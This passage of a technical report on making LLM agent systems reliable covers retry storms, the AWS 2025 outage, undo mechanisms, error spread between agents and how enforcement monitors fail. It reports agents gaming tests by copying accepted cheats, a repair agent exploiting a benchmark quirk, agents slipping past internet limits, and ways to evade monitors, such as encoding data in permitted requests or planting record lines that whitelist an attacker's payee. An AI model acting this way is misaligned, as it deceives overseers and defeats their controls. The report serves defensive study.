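A repeated request takes work to process even when it changes nothing, and that work falls on a service that may already be struggling. Suppose an agent tries a failing tool up to three times. The runtime makes three attempts at each of those calls, the tool's server makes three attempts to reach a payments service, and the payments service makes three attempts to reach its database. If the database is down, it receives

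3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

calls for one payment. A hundred agents with one payment each would send it 8,100.

This is the worst case, in which every attempt fails. If a single attempt fails with probability *p*, a layer that makes up to three attempts sends 1 + *p* + *p*² requests on average and fails altogether with probability *p*³. The layer above it then faces *p*³ as its own failure rate. Multiplying the four layers, and assuming that attempts fail independently, gives:

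| Attempts that fail at the database | Average calls per payment |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 100% | 81 |

In normal operation the retries add almost no load, so nobody notices them. As more database calls fail, the retries increase the load steeply, which causes still more failures and retries. Retrying in only one of the four layers would limit the worst case to three calls.

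Retries are hardest to limit at the agent layer. Ordinary software counts its attempts, but a model can reword the call, switch to a similar tool or restart the task, and a simple counter records each of these as a new request.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, disrupted services in its Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure of conventional automation, but the failure is a useful model for agents. The software acted within its permissions but used outdated information, and repeated attempts then delayed the recovery.

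DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One component, the Planner, regularly draws up a plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, work independently to put the newest plan into effect. On 19 October they interfered with each other:

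1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began applying it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of them and started a clean-up to delete plans that were much older.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check, AWS writes, "was stale by this time".
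4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. DynamoDB's main address no longer led to any machine, and the inconsistent state prevented every Enactor from applying further plans. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

Each Enactor replaced plans in a single transaction, so no plan was ever half applied. But it checked a plan's freshness only once, at the start, outside the transaction. A conditional write of the kind Zheng and colleagues tested would have rejected the old plan, and a similar condition on the clean-up would have stopped it from deleting a plan in active use.

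AWS restored the DNS records after about two and a half hours, but other services stayed down. The software that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a lease on each server every few minutes, and many leases had expired during the outage. When the software tried to renew them all, there were so many that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse". Engineers ended it by limiting the incoming work and restarting some of the machines, and had restored all the leases about three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

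Automated health checks then tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, marked them unhealthy, removed them from service and soon put them back. These repeated changes added to the load on the checking system and caused it to take working capacity offline. Engineers stopped this by switching off the automatic removal.

The support centre failed for a different reason. It was designed to bypass the account system if that system didn't respond. In the outage, the account system responded with invalid answers, and legitimate customers couldn't open support cases. As in ToolMaze, wrong answers were harder to handle than an error.

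### Circuit breakers, budgets and quotas

A circuit breaker is software that stops calls to a failing service. While the breaker is closed, calls pass through and it counts the failures. If there are too many, say ten in a minute, it opens and rejects further calls immediately. After a pause it lets one test call through, and closes again if that call succeeds. All agents that use a service should share one breaker, since otherwise each has to detect the outage separately.

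When the breaker refuses a request, the runtime should tell the agent that the service is unavailable and that the request was not sent. Agents handle explicit errors well. In LIMBO, they caused duplicates in only 0.4% of runs when services returned an error such as "unavailable, retry later". The runtime can't give the same assurance about requests that timed out before the breaker opened, so it still has to check those.

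A retry budget limits load before things get that bad. If a layer's retries are capped at 10% of its original requests, the layer can increase the load by at most a tenth. Four such layers increase it by at most 46% (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), instead of multiplying it by 81.

Limits on spending need particular care during an outage, because the runtime doesn't know how much the agent has spent. It should count every payment with an unknown outcome as if it had gone through:

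allow ⇔ confirmed + unresolved + proposed ≤ limit

Suppose the daily limit is £1,000, the bank has confirmed payments of £400, and a payment of £300 has timed out. If the agent proposes another £350, a guard that counts only confirmed payments calculates a total of £750 and allows it. The true total could be £1,050, so the guard should refuse until somebody has established whether the £300 payment went through.

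Rate limits restrict how much harm an agent can do before anyone notices. If the backup agent may delete only five backups an hour, the company can lose at most five to an outdated list in the first hour. AWS is adding a similar limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. It will also limit incoming work in one of its systems according to the length of the queue. Such limits can disrupt service, as when AWS's customers continued to get "request limit exceeded" errors while engineers held back the load.

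Separate quotas prevent one agent's retries from using up what others need. If a hundred agents share a pool of connections to the approvals system, a few that retry constantly can occupy all of them. An operator can give each agent its own share and reserve some connections for urgent work, such as cancelling an order. During its outage, AWS slowed down background jobs in one service to leave capacity for requests that someone was waiting on. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) offers slight evidence from agents that configure shared networks, where the network's own separation between customers contained the damage whichever interface the agents used. This is a pilot result, with only four runs per interface under faults.

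### Staged commits and undo

None of these limits repairs a job that stopped halfway. If an agent has booked a hotel and a hire car and the flight then turns out to be unavailable, somebody has to cancel the first two. A method from 1987, the saga, prepares for this by pairing each step *Tᵢ* with a compensating step *Cᵢ* that reverses it. If the fourth step fails, the system runs

*C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

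*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies compensating steps, which undo earlier actions, to groups of agents. The system records each action, its result and what depends on it outside the model's context, so that the compensating steps don't rely on the model's memory. In one example of that memory failing, Pat has to collect friends from an airport for a wedding, and an accident at one o'clock triples the travel time. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat setting off for the airport just after one, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. The paper compares the system with four models on four scheduling problems and presents individual cases, not success rates. The problems involved no real bookings, so they provide little evidence about how well cancellation works in an outage.

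Undoing a step afterwards can't help if the step was an email. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, treat each action according to whether software can reverse or postpone it. In their example, an agent books a trip and sends a confirmation:

1. The agent books the hotel, flight and car. Atomix lets these calls through immediately because it can cancel them later.
2. The agent sends the confirmation email. Atomix holds it back and tells the agent that it is in the queue.
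3. When all calls have finished, the runtime seals the group, and nothing more can join it.
4. If every step succeeded and no earlier work on the same bookings is still unfinished, Atomix commits the group and releases the email. If a step failed, it cancels the bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

For the test in the last step, Atomix gives each group *T* a position *e*(*T*) in a single order. It commits the group only if

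frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or changed

The frontier of a booking reaches a position only when all earlier groups that involve that booking have finished.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery with GPT-4.1 on 30 retail tasks, giving each tool call a 30% chance of a fault. With Atomix, 57% of tasks ended correctly and without leftover effects. Six other methods achieved between 0 and 7%, but simply restoring the agent's saved state and replaying its work achieved 53%, one task fewer than Atomix.

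The difference was clearer for emails. In 500 trials, the agent tried to send an email as part of a job that then failed or became invalid:

| Method | Emails sent anyway, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating steps only | 400 |
| Restoring saved state and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email in the wrong category | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other designs that hold emails back also sent none by mistake, so the protection comes from holding the email and is not unique to Atomix. Atomix's protection also depends on the person who classifies the tools. If they wrongly mark email as reversible, Atomix releases it at once, as the last row shows.

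Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use undo for agents that repair cloud systems. STRATUS scores how badly the system is doing by adding up alerts, breaches of service agreements and unhealthy machines, each with a weight. If μ is this score, the agent keeps a repair only when

μ(after) ≤ μ(before)

and otherwise reverses it. In one example, a faulty software update raises the score from 15 to 30, and STRATUS undoes the update to bring it back to 15. Each repair can contain at most 20 commands. The agent may take only actions that have an undo, so STRATUS refuses a destructive command or replaces it with a reversible one, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

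With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems. It solved three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. A failed repair evidently left the system in a state from which the next attempt rarely succeeded. On another benchmark, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but in eight problems it exploited a quirk of the test by restarting a component, which removed the artificial fault. Restarting would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong configuration.

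The rule restricts the state in which STRATUS leaves the system, but not what happens during the repair. In one successful upgrade in the paper, the score rises from 15 to 22 before falling to 11, and customers would notice the temporary rise. The guarantee also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that nobody else changes the system during the repair. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, found only one study of agent applications in production, and most of the evidence for such practices came from code repositories and test environments.

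### What undo cannot reach

A compensating step is a new action that may not undo every effect of the first. Cancelling a hotel booking can incur a fee. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it, because the customer was still charged. An apology doesn't make the recipient forget an email, and nobody can restore a deleted backup if it was the only copy.

Undoing an action can also fail because of the same outage that made it necessary. The cancellation has to reach the hotel's server, which may be the one that is down. Worse, if a booking request times out and the agent cancels it to be safe, the server may find no booking to cancel and then process the delayed request a minute later. The customer then has a room even though the agent's record shows the trip as cancelled.

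Holding actions back can still leave a job half done if it includes two irreversible actions, such as a payment and an email announcing it. The runtime has to release one first. If the payment succeeds and the mail server then fails permanently, no software above the two services can prevent the job from being left incomplete. Atomix then stops and reports which action went out.

The runtime therefore needs to check an action of this kind as late as possible before it takes effect, since the facts may change while the action waits in the queue. Some actions can be made reversible instead. The backup agent could move old copies to a holding area that deletes them after a week, much as Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours. Bank transfers usually can't be undone this way. For Northfield's invoice, the runtime should check the account, the approval and the spending limit immediately before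 it releases the payment, and send the same identifier with every attempt. If the bank doesn't accept identifiers and the outcome stays unknown, someone should ask the bank whether the payment went through before the agent pays again.

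## How do errors spread from one agent to another, and what contains them?

An error spreads between agents when one agent uses another's output as input and drops the stated uncertainty and the source. Suppose three agents share the backup job. The first reads the storage logs and writes, "Tuesday's backup seems to have finished, but I couldn't open it." The second turns this into a plan: "Tuesday's backup is complete, so delete Monday's." The third receives only the plan, so it can't tell that the first agent was unsure or that nobody has opened the file.

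*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and a file store. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

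### Why multiplying the steps misleads

If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result, the whole chain is right with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

This is a useful warning, but it assumes that agents never repair earlier mistakes and that their mistakes are independent.

Suppose instead that an agent that receives faulty work repairs it with probability *c*. If *r* is the reliability of each step and *pₖ* the chance that the work is right after *k* steps, then

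*pₖ₊₁* = *r* × *pₖ* + *c* × (1 − *pₖ*)

If *r* is 95%, a ten-step run ends correctly 73% of the time when *c* is 10% and 88% of the time when *c* is 35%.

An estimate that assumes agents make independent mistakes can be too high or too low. If every agent fails on the same 5% of jobs, a chain of them still finishes 95% correctly, but the agents can't catch one another's mistakes. When three agents vote on a yes-or-no question and each is right 95% of the time, the majority is wrong in 0.7% of cases if their mistakes are independent and in 5% if they always make the same ones. Real models fall in between. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Mixing models from different companies reduces the problem only partly, since the AI Village agents already came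 from different companies.

### How often agents correct one another

In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues ran 500 chains of two or three models on subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored how poorly each was supported, from 0 (best) to 1. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Of the claims they tracked from one model to the next, 35% corrected earlier errors and only 7% were errors that had got worse. But factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because the models also removed correct details.

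The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first in these chains and LLaMA-3-70B always third, so the improvement may partly reflect the change of model. In a separate test that varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it answered first and about 0.33 when it answered last. Reading earlier answers therefore seems to help, but this gain is little more than half of the headline improvement.

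These models were also well placed to correct errors, because each one answered the same question again from general knowledge. But in most real pipelines, each agent builds on the previous agent's work. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

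### Where an error takes hold

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved into the first agent's instructions in each of six popular multi-agent frameworks. The agents could not have spotted the error from general knowledge. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in groups that included a reviewer.

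The researchers describe the spread with a model borrowed from epidemics. In each round, an agent adopts the error from another agent that holds it with probability β, and an agent that holds it drops it with probability δ. If every agent reads the output of *d* others, an error that starts small will grow when

β × *d* > δ

For other networks, the spectral radius of the connection matrix (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value) replaces *d*. This condition describes growth through loops, so an error can still travel the whole length of a one-way chain even though the chain's spectral radius is zero. In the tests, agents picked up the error easily (the best-fitting β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92) and almost never dropped it (δ was never above 0.025).

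How far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. Two of the frameworks use a star layout, in which a central manager passes work to and from the other agents. An error planted in the manager reached every agent, but an error planted in a worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. Correcting an error late also leaves more to repair. An error corrected at the second step had already contaminated one round of work on average, and an error corrected at the sixth had contaminated almost four.

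The infection rates were high partly because the researchers put the notice in the models' instructions, which models are trained to trust. A plain false claim inserted as an ordinary message rarely affected the final result, but adding a phrase such as "per company policy" corrupted 85 to 100% of results in five frameworks and 32 to 52% in the sixth. Agents therefore seem to resist a bare claim fairly well, but not one that appears to carry authority.

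### Predicting the spread from single agents

An operator would like to know where a group of agents is fragile before an error finds the weak point. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, propose a method called REPA. They run the same task with and without a planted error, and measure how much each agent's input and output change. This gives an estimate of how strongly each agent passes errors on. REPA then multiplies these factors along each path through the group and adds up the paths:

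error in the result ≈ error at the start × Σ (product of the factors along each path)

Suppose a planner passes on 0.8 of an error, each of two workers passes on 0.5, and an editor that combines their work passes on 0.6. Each path contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the two paths together carry about 0.48 of the error into the result. The full method tracks several kinds of error together, such as false facts and irrelevant content, and accounts for agents turning one kind into another.

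REPA's ranking of which conditions would suffer most correlated with the measured ranking at 0.83 to 0.85 across six layouts and three Qwen models. A model fitted directly from the planted error to the final result, leaving out the agents in between, reached 0.36 to 0.58. REPA was only slightly better than the direct model at predicting the size of the damage, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26. It is therefore more useful for deciding where to put a check than for estimating how much harm an error will do.

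REPA can also help find the source of a fault. When the researchers disabled one agent, REPA identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose behaviour had changed most. That simpler method often picks an agent that has only passed on another agent's mistake.

In the same experiments, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average when every agent received the same planted error with the task. It fell by 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the error, probably because the others still had the correct material.

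### Cheating spreads differently

Agents can also copy one another's behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

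In the team experiments, agents could open a file with their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected. The main results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, were:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
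| A cheat that an AI reviewer had, in nearly every case, rejected | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The teams' instructions also stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they worked without teammates, so the 94% is not purely the effect of seeing a cheat.

This is the spread of conduct rather than false information, because the record was accurate. The teammate's code had passed the tests, and the system had accepted it. In the notation used earlier, the agent's picture of the state *ŝ* matched the actual state *s*, and the agent broke the rule *g* anyway. The agents may have wrongly believed that cheating was permitted, since their written reasoning often cited the acceptance as a justification, but the rule was still in their instructions. A note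 saying that the record was purely informational reduced cheating by another model, GPT-4.1, only slightly, from 86% to 80%. The record also showed agents a method that worked, which may explain why many also copied cheats that had been rejected.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent read the code of six neighbours. One planted cheater raised the share of cheats from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case outside Vaid's experiments, on a platform that automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

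Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unmarked cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. The cheating did not always persist, and none of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on a second problem. Cheating also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

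### Checks at each hand-over

The simplest way to preserve doubt is to record it in a separate field. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents hand work over in a fixed form instead of free text. In their example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight without mentioning the departure city, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office. A form would block the booking until somebody filled in the departure airport. The backup agents could use a form with fields for the source of each claim and the time and result of any verification. The runtime should fill these in, as it does with provenance labels, since an agent that is wrong about the backup may also be wrong about having verified it.

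A form can't show that a completed field is true. Xie and colleagues therefore built a layer that checks the content of messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record, and returns the message to its sender if any claim contradicts it. Claims that the record doesn't settle go through marked as uncertain, or to a separate check against outside evidence. The researchers compared three settings of this layer with other defences:

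| Defence | Results free of the planted error | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Claim record, no outside checks | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Claim record, outside checks for central agents | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Claim record, outside checks for every agent | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
| AGrail, which screens whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
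| Limits on which agent may pass work to which | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |

AGrail and the routing limits kept the error out mostly by preventing the group from finishing. The table also supports using the network's layout to decide which agents to check, because extending the outside checks from central agents to every agent nearly doubled the cost and gained about one percentage point.

The layer did less well in LangGraph, one of the star frameworks, where even the strictest setting kept only 77% of results clean when the error was disguised as an urgent security fix. The outside checks also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves, so a company with no such source, or an outdated one, should expect weaker protection.

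### Quarantining what depends on a bad claim

By the time somebody finds an error, other agents may have built on it. Deleting o3's original message would not have ended the search in the AI Village, because the empty file would still have been there. A runtime that records which outputs depend on which can quarantine the bad claim *x* together with everything derived from it:

quarantine(*x*) = {*x*} ∪ {every *y* that depends on *x*, directly or through other outputs}

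For the backup job, this covers the claim about Tuesday's backup, the plan to delete Monday's, and any deletion still waiting to run. The runtime hides these from other agents and blocks the pending actions. It also lists the actions that already took effect, so someone can undo them where possible. A quarantined conclusion can return if other evidence supports it.

The runtime can quarantine less work if it records dependencies more finely. TheLEAST detailed method is to assume that everything an agent writes depends on everything in its context. This is easy to record and misses nothing that passed through the context, but a single bad message could put days of good work in quarantine. Recording the dependencies of single claims loses less work, but it needs a model to split up the text and match reworded claims, and the model can miss some. In a test by Xie and colleagues, the share of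 clean results fell to 40% when their layer handled whole messages instead of single claims.

Finding an error is not enough if agents can still pass on the bad claims. When the researchers kept the checks but removed blocking and rollback, only 3% of results were clean, about the same as with no defence (2%). This version also used almost five times as many tokens as the undefended group.

For cheating, the corresponding step would be to remove rejected cheats from the shared record instead of leaving them there with a label. Vaid suggests this but did not test it.

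### Detecting an attack that uses several channels

Agents also influence one another without sending messages. An attacker might get one agent to store a false note in shared memory. A second agent might then use the note in a tool call, and the output could mislead a third. Each step can look harmless by itself.

CASPIAN, a monitor by Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, follows messages, shared memory, tool outputs and execution together. After each turn, it estimates how well one agent's activity predicts what another does next, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It puts these estimates into a matrix and tracks the two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. The monitor starts to suspect an attack when influence grows and the ratio

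λ₂ / λ₁

rises, which indicates that separate patterns of influence are merging. Before raising an alarm, it also looks for further signs, such as influence spreading over several channels or the pattern persisting over several turns.

In AutoGen, a framework in which agents talk to one another, CASPIAN caught 87% of attacks and raised false alarms in 5% of harmless runs. It caught 79% of attacks within five turns. The best competing detector that also works while the agents are running caught 65% overall and 52% within five turns. A language model that reviewed the complete record afterwards caught 71%. Averaged over all frameworks, CASPIAN caught 79% of attacks when it monitored every channel and 61% when it monitored only messages.

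A false alarm rate of 5% is high if attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand contains an attack, a thousand runs produce about 50 false alarms and at most one real alarm. An operator could use these alarms to slow the agents down or call a person, but would not want every alarm to stop the work.

Five turns can also be too late, because in tests by Xie and colleagues, an error planted in the first agent took only about three message steps to spread through groups in which every agent talks to every other. CASPIAN only detects attacks, so something else has to block them. A quarantine also needs to start from the right place. CASPIAN identified the agent where the attack began in 73 to 86% of cases, but identified all three key agents (the origin, the strongest amplifier and the main relay) in only 33 to 51%. The researchers have not tested CASPIAN against attackers who know how it works.

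### Limiting what one agent's word can authorise

An enforced limit works even if nobody detects the error. If the guard on `delete_backup` reads the storage and approvals systems directly, it blocks the deletion of Monday's backup even if every agent in the company treats Tuesday's as fine, because agreement among agents isn't one of its inputs.

The main way around such limits is the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security. An agent that may not delete backups asks one that may, and the second agent treats the request as an order from someone entitled to give it. Reid and colleagues note that language models are particularly prone to this because their training doesn't teach them to question the authority behind a prompt. They recommend two rules. Permissions should shrink with each delegation, so that if *P* is the set of actions an agent may take, then

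*P*(sub-agent) ⊆ *P*(agent that delegates to it)

and the sub-agent should receive only what its task requires, as in CapScope. The runtime should also check authority again at every privileged action, because a message from another agent is not proof of permission. If an agent without deletion rights makes a request, the runtime should judge the request by that agent's rights and not only by those of the agent that carries it out.

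Permissions also have to end when the work does. If an operator stops a main agent but its sub-agents keep running, they may continue to act on their instructions without supervision. Stopping an agent should stop everything it has started, and each sub-agent should have an expiry time in case the stop signal gets lost. Circuit breakers and shared budgets limit what the whole group can do in the meantime.

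Detection and enforced limits deal with different kinds of damage. A limit can prevent an irreversible deletion that detection might catch only after the backup is gone. But a limit on actions does not remove a false claim from the agents' shared files. The AI Village agents wasted four days without taking any forbidden action, and an analysis based on an invented figure can mislead its reader even if every agent stays within its permissions. For that kind of error, an operator needs the records and quarantine, and can usually act a little late without serious harm.

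The cheating agents in Vaid's experiments also used tools they were allowed to use. The weak point was the automatic check, which accepted any code that passed the visible tests and so marked one agent's cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. An agent could then no longer get its work accepted by copying a cheat written for the visible tests.

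## How do enforcement layers themselves fail?

Enforcement software can crash, leave a route unchecked, apply a badly written rule, or block so much legitimate work that its operator switches it off. There are also rules that no monitor can enforce, however well built.

### Failing open or failing closed

Suppose the guard on `delete_backup` needs the approvals system, and that system is down. If the guard fails closed, nobody can delete a backup until the system returns, even if the disk is nearly full. If it fails open, every deletion in the meantime goes ahead unchecked. Failing closed is the better choice when

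*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

where *p* is the chance that a call during the outage is one the guard would have rejected, *H* is the harm such a call does, and *D* is the cost of refusing a legitimate call. Say that *p* is 1% and refusing a call costs £5 in extra storage. If a wrong deletion loses records worth £50,000, the left side is £500 and the right side about £5, so the guard should fail closed. If the agent only wants to rename a backup, and correcting a wrong name costs £2, the guard can fail open.

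If an action is reversible, *H* is limited to the effort of undoing it. A reasonable rule is to fail closed for irreversible actions and fail open for actions that are easy to reverse, while logging them for a later check. Reading a confidential file counts as irreversible if the agent can also send messages, since nobody can take back a leak. Commands that make things safer, such as stopping an agent or revoking a token, should work even when the guard is down. If an attacker can crash the guard, *p* may be close to 1 during an outage, which favours failing closed.

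A guard can also fail open by design, as the airline gates described earlier do. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested another such system, in which one language model, the verifier, checks another model's tool calls. After the verifier rejects three proposals in a row, the system carries out the last one anyway so that the run can continue. This happened in 28 runs, only one of which completed its task.

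Neither setting helps when a check finishes with a wrong answer, as in the AWS outage, where the account system responded with invalid data.

### Routes the monitor does not see

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves that a monitor can keep an agent within its limits even if an attacker controls the model. In the paper's example, a security firm's agent tests a client's website. The agent may make up to 10,000 requests, all of them read-only and to the client's own subdomains, and may report only to the firm's dashboard. One page redirects it to a different domain, and another contains hidden instructions to send its findings to an attacker. The monitor refuses both requests because the addresses are out of scope, regardless of why the agent made them.

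The proof assumes that everything the agent does to the outside world reaches the monitor first, as a correctly described event. David and colleagues call this the effect observability assumption. If the agent finds a connection that bypasses the monitor, the theorem remains true but no longer protects the client. In the July 2026 incident mentioned earlier, OpenAI's agents got around the limits on their internet access and reached Hugging Face's production systems.

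A monitor can also fail when it sees an action but not the details needed to judge whether the action is allowed. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can see which address the agent contacts, but encryption hides whether the request reads a page or changes one. To enforce a read-only limit, the monitor has to inspect the request before it is encrypted. The monitor also relies on the tools to declare what kind of data each message contains. An agent can encode its findings in the wording or timing of permitted requests without breaking any rule the monitor can check.

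An operator can look for such gaps before the agent starts work. Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model try to escape the test environment, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The company concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its first scan for past failures, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and these included the fourth incident.

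### Who writes the rules

Lee and Lee propose that an agent should be subject to policy but never its author, by which they mean whoever makes the policy binding. An agent may still write a draft if somebody else decides whether to publish it. They want this separation because the drafting agent reads text from outsiders. In their setting, an agent inspects a company's tables and drafts rules for sharing the data with customers. A customer could plant an instruction in a column name or a sample value, and the resulting rule would then govern that customer's own agents.

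Human approval solves this only if the person can see what a draft changes. Lee and Lee made 90 single edits to a data-sharing agreement and evaluated each on 344,512 requests. With no filter in place, 75 of the edits changed what somebody was allowed or obliged to do. Six edits kept the policy's wording and changed only the classification of a data field, like relabelling salaries from "confidential" to "internal". All six changed permissions, but a tool that compared the old and new policy texts passed them all.

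Whoever can change a label can change a permission, so labels are part of the policy, and changing one needs the same review as adding a rule. This is also why it matters that the released version of FIDES trusts unlabeled data. A reviewer can replay past calls under the old and new policies and read the ones whose outcomes differ, which would show the effect of a changed label as well as a change to the policy's wording.

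Even without an attacker, models make mistakes when they write rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a system whose model-written rules covered 71% of the necessary constraints. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 25 to 34% of models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. The review calls this very weak evidence, and current models probably do better. But a mistranslated rule can still be valid code, and a guard will then run it without any error to warn the operator.

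### People who are asked too often

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual actions. A single coding task, such as reorganising the login code, can trigger dozens of requests. Wang and colleagues compare these requests with browser security warnings, where earlier work found that people clicked through more than 90% without reading them.

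Suppose a developer gets 200 approval requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A harmful request then arrives once every 50 working days on average. By that time the developer has approved thousands of requests without anything going wrong.

An "always allow" button means fewer permission requests, but each click permanently widens what the agent may do. Wang and colleagues found no product with a principled way to narrow permissions again. Professional reviewers make similar mistakes. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

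Careful review also takes a lot of people. Lee and Lee estimate, from the share of edits that needed review, that a data-sharing network would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participants. An operator should therefore ask for human review only when an action is irreversible and the guard can't settle it from a record. If the approvals system already shows that the owner agreed to a deletion, asking somebody again only adds to the reviewers' work.

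### False alarms

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how often general rules stop legitimate work. They wrote five rules, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting. They then replayed recorded runs through a monitor without running any agent. The recordings came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of attacks built from steps that look harmless individually.

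| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

An alarm is 2.4 times as likely in a successful AgentDojo attack as in a harmless run (70.1% versus 29.3%). But if one run in a thousand is a successful attack, only about one alarm in 420 is genuine. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for a person to review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

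The 29.3% depends on the recordings as much as on the rules. An AgentDojo user gives only one instruction, at the start, so no run contains a later approval. A rule against payment without approval therefore flagged every payment, and the rules fired on 79.2% of the harmless banking runs but only 11.1% of the harmless travel runs. In τ-bench, the predecessor of the airline benchmark discussed earlier, the policy tells agents to ask before they change anything, and users gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of conversations. The same rules would probably raise fewer false alarms there. An alarm also doesn't always prevent a task from being completed, since a live agent could ask for the missing approval and continue.

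The payment rule did better when it fired only for payees that had not appeared earlier in the account data. False alarms on harmless banking runs fell from 44% to 24%, while the share of successful attacks it caught fell less, from 79% to 70%. The false alarm rates come from only 25 runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs with various models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms.

### Records that an attacker can write into

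The narrower rule depends on which payees are familiar, and the monitor determines this from the record of the run. An attacker can write part of that record. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that named the attacker's account and looked like an entry in the account data. The monitor then treated the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the 403 banking runs it had previously flagged. The same method worked in 99% of 203 office runs, where the rule concerned email recipients. The software that read the record accepted anything in the right format, so the planted line did not need to mislead a language model.

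The fix was to count a payee as known only if the name came from a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and the rule caught as many attacks as before with no additional false alarms. An attacker who controls the system that answers the lookup could still get through.

### Rules or a model as the monitor

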